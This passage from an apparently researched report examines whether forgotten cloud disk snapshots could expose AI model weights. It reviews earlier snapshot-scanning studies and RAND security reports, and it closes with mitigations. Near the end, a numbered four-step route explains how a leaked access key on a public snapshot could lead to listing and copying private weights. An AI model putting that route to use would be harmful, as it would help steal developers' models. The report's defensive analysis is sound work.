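Two other features of the tool make such copies harder to identify and remove. A default policy can copy snapshots to another region, but the copies lose their tags, the labels a company might use to record what a disk was for. The tool also can't manage snapshots made in any other way, according to AWS, so it won't delete one the engineer took by hand before a risky experiment.

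A list of models would help only if it included the backups. The Vector Institute (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, tells its staff to record downloaded weights in a file called MODEL_TRACKING.md, which covers the folder where the institute keeps those weights. A company with a similar list could still miss a snapshot of the disk that held the folder.

### Whether earlier searches would have noticed

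Most of the earlier studies could not have found weights. Duo didn't open any snapshots, Mitiga and McCarthy opened databases, and the two academic groups searched more than a decade before the current generation of language models. Bishop Fox opened disks in 2019 but picked out files whose names suggested passwords or keys.

CloudQuarry is the most relevant search, because it opened thousands of disks after language models had become valuable. It skipped every image with a disk larger than 200 GB. A model with 100 billion parameters fills 200 GB at 16 bits per parameter, leaving no room for an operating system, so no single disk that CloudQuarry searched could have held a larger model at that precision.

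The filter also excluded some small models because it used disk size rather than the amount of data on the disk. The model in Google's example takes up roughly 14 GB but is on a 300 GiB disk. CloudQuarry would have skipped an Amazon image with a disk that size.

CloudQuarry's program saved only files smaller than 25 MB from the disks it searched, apart from a few folders that it copied whole. A 25 MB file can hold 12.5 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth of a 7-billion-parameter model.

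The .git folders are a possible exception. Downloading a model from Hugging Face with Git may leave a second copy of the weights in the .git folder, so CloudQuarry's program could have collected a few models by chance. It can't have collected many, because all the repositories together took up a little over 400 GB, about as much as 30 copies of a 14 GB model. Gitleaks wouldn't have flagged them, since it scans for credentials.

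The limit of 50 images per account could also matter, because a company that builds a new image for each version of its model may soon exceed it.

CloudQuarry reported no model weights, but this is almost no evidence that large models weren't exposed and only weak evidence that small ones weren't. Trend Micro's study of open container registries, the only study that counted AI models, suggests that researchers who look for exposed models will find some.

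Somebody with the lists of file names that CloudQuarry saved from each disk could search them inexpensively for model weights, without starting a server. They could look for ".safetensors", ".pth" and ".h5", which AWS gives as examples of endings for model files.

Folder names would help researchers choose which files to examine next. A file in a folder called "gemma-7b" is probably a public model, while one in "our-model-final" deserves a closer look. The sample Security Café published includes file names and locations but no sizes, so researchers would have to reopen the most promising images, if they are still public, to check how large the files are.

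If the lists contained no model files, probably fewer than about one in 9,000 images of this kind would contain one. That estimate would not apply to bigger disks. The 1,080 images that CloudQuarry removed because of their disks would be a better place to look for large models. Searching them need not be very expensive, since a program can list the files on a disk without reading all its data.

### Whether AI developers make the same mistakes

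There are good reasons to think some AI developers have made similar mistakes. They may have many cloud accounts, use tools that copy disks automatically, and employ people who leave before cleaning up after their projects. Microsoft's AI researchers published a link to backups of two workstations, and the company's security team missed it for almost three years. Most of the companies CloudQuarry warned did not answer, so an AI start-up with an exposed disk might be slow to respond too.

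*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes about 40 ways an attacker could steal weights. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Picking AI's brain*, these include settings that give access by mistake and additional copies of weights that nobody monitors properly. The list shows that RAND considers these routes plausible, but not how often anyone has used them. RAND also warned that sufficient security might require investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be".

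The main objection is that the snapshot owners in these studies are a poor guide to the few companies that train the most capable models. A leading developer has far more to lose and can afford a team whose only job is to protect its weights.

Leading developers also limit who receives the weights. In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Others could use its most capable models only through an interface hosted by OpenAI. A customer that uses a model this way never has the weights, so its backups can't contain them. However, the statement is three years old and covers only copies given to other companies, not those made by OpenAI's own staff.

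A later RAND report on protecting the ideas behind AI models says its more basic measures are close to industry practices that most leading developers "might already be implementing". This supports the objection only weakly, because "might" leaves open whether they are.

The argument from encryption is stronger, because a developer that encrypts every disk is safe from this particular mistake. But outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has done this in every account and region, including those used for old experiments.

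Some newer proposals go much further. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable state-backed attackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes data centres designed specifically to run trained models, with fixed software and some one-way data connections. An engineer there should find it very hard to accidentally copy weights to an ordinary cloud account.

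But the restrictions would make these buildings impractical for many purposes, and RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The buildings are for models that have finished training. Forgotten copies seem more likely to come from earlier work, when researchers save many versions and try them on different machines. A secure building also doesn't protect copies that people made before the model arrived there.

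The comparison is more convincing for universities, start-ups and ordinary companies like the shop. They are likely to follow the cloud providers' instructions, and few have anyone whose job is to keep track of weights. But losing their weights would usually be less dangerous. The shop's chatbot is mostly a model that anyone can download, so a thief would gain little beyond the additional training, though the model might repeat parts of the customers' emails.

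The most worrying cases may be companies that fall between these two groups because they train valuable models of their own but have small security teams. The AI company whose leaked token gave Wiz access to about 1,000 private models may be one of them.

### Public copies and private forgotten ones

The snapshot that the shop's engineer left behind is private, like almost all backups. Strangers can't see it on Amazon's list or open it unless somebody also makes it public, which would be a separate mistake.

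The searches covered only public snapshots, so they can't show how common forgotten copies are. If AI developers had thousands of forgotten private snapshots containing model weights, Morris and the CloudQuarry researchers would not have seen any of them.

If there are ten million disk snapshots in total, Morris's upper estimate means that about one in 8,000 is exposed. At that rate, a company with 100 forgotten snapshots of weights would have only about a 1% chance that at least one was public. If there are a billion snapshots, the chance would be about 0.01%. These rough figures assume that the company is as careless as the average customer and that each snapshot becomes public independently, though a faulty script could publish all 100 at once.

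Forgetting a snapshot still increases the risk, because there is more time for someone to make it public by mistake and nobody is watching for that. A private copy is also available to anyone with enough access to the account, such as an intruder or a former employee whose access the company never removed. Block Public Access would not stop them from sharing the copy with their own cloud account.

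Only the owner can look for private copies. The owner could list its snapshots in every region and first check those whose original volume no longer exists. Checking a snapshot means building a disk from it and looking for model files. This is tedious, and outside researchers can't do it, so any count of forgotten private copies would have to come from developers or from cloud providers that have their customers' permission to look.

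### How a small disk can lead to a large model

An outsider doesn't need a public copy of the weights if a different public disk contains a key to the account where the company keeps them. The theft could happen like this:

1. The outsider opens a public snapshot or image of an ordinary web server and finds an access key in a settings file.
2. He asks Amazon which user and account the key belongs to.
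3. If the key has permission, he lists the account's private snapshots and storage buckets.
4. He downloads the weights from a bucket, or shares a snapshot that contains them with his own account and copies it.

Forgotten private copies are also at risk here, because they appear on the list in the third step along with the copies in use.

CloudQuarry is much better evidence for this route than for exposed weights. Its filters hid large models but not keys, which are usually in small files. The researchers completed the first two steps for 121 keys, but they did not search the accounts for valuable data, so nobody knows whether any of them held weights. Security Café lists the affected companies' fields, such as health research and telecommunications, and does not mention AI developers.

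Most leaked keys would be of little use to someone trying to steal a model, since the typical account in Truffle Security's study spent almost nothing. But large models need expensive graphics processors, so an account that runs a large model should stand out by its spending.

Keeping weights off a server's disk doesn't always prevent a snapshot from exposing them. A server that downloads its model at startup needs permission to fetch it, and AWS mentions the need for authentication as a drawback of this method. If the server's owner stores the access key on the disk, even a small snapshot with no weights in it can give access to them.

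Following Google Cloud's instructions can also leave a credential on a disk. The customer creates a Hugging Face token and types it into a command, which the computer may save in its command history. Balduzzi and colleagues found credentials in such histories on public images. The token in Google's example is for a model that anyone can download after accepting its licence, but a company that keeps its own models on Hugging Face could expose them in the same way.

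Wiz's discovery of the token for private models is the closest documented case. That token was on GitHub, not on a public disk, but CloudQuarry found thousands of code repositories on public images.

The size of the weights would not protect them for long. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download a 2 TB model in about four and a half hours. Encryption may not help either, because a thief who steals an access key with full control of the account can often use the encryption key as well.

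Temporary credentials are safer. Amazon can give them to a running server, and they expire within hours, so an old snapshot of the server's disk would not contain a usable key.

A company can also keep its weights and its web servers in separate accounts, so that a key from a web server doesn't give access to the weights. This fails if the key belongs to the account that manages all the others, as some of the leaked keys in Truffle Security's study did.
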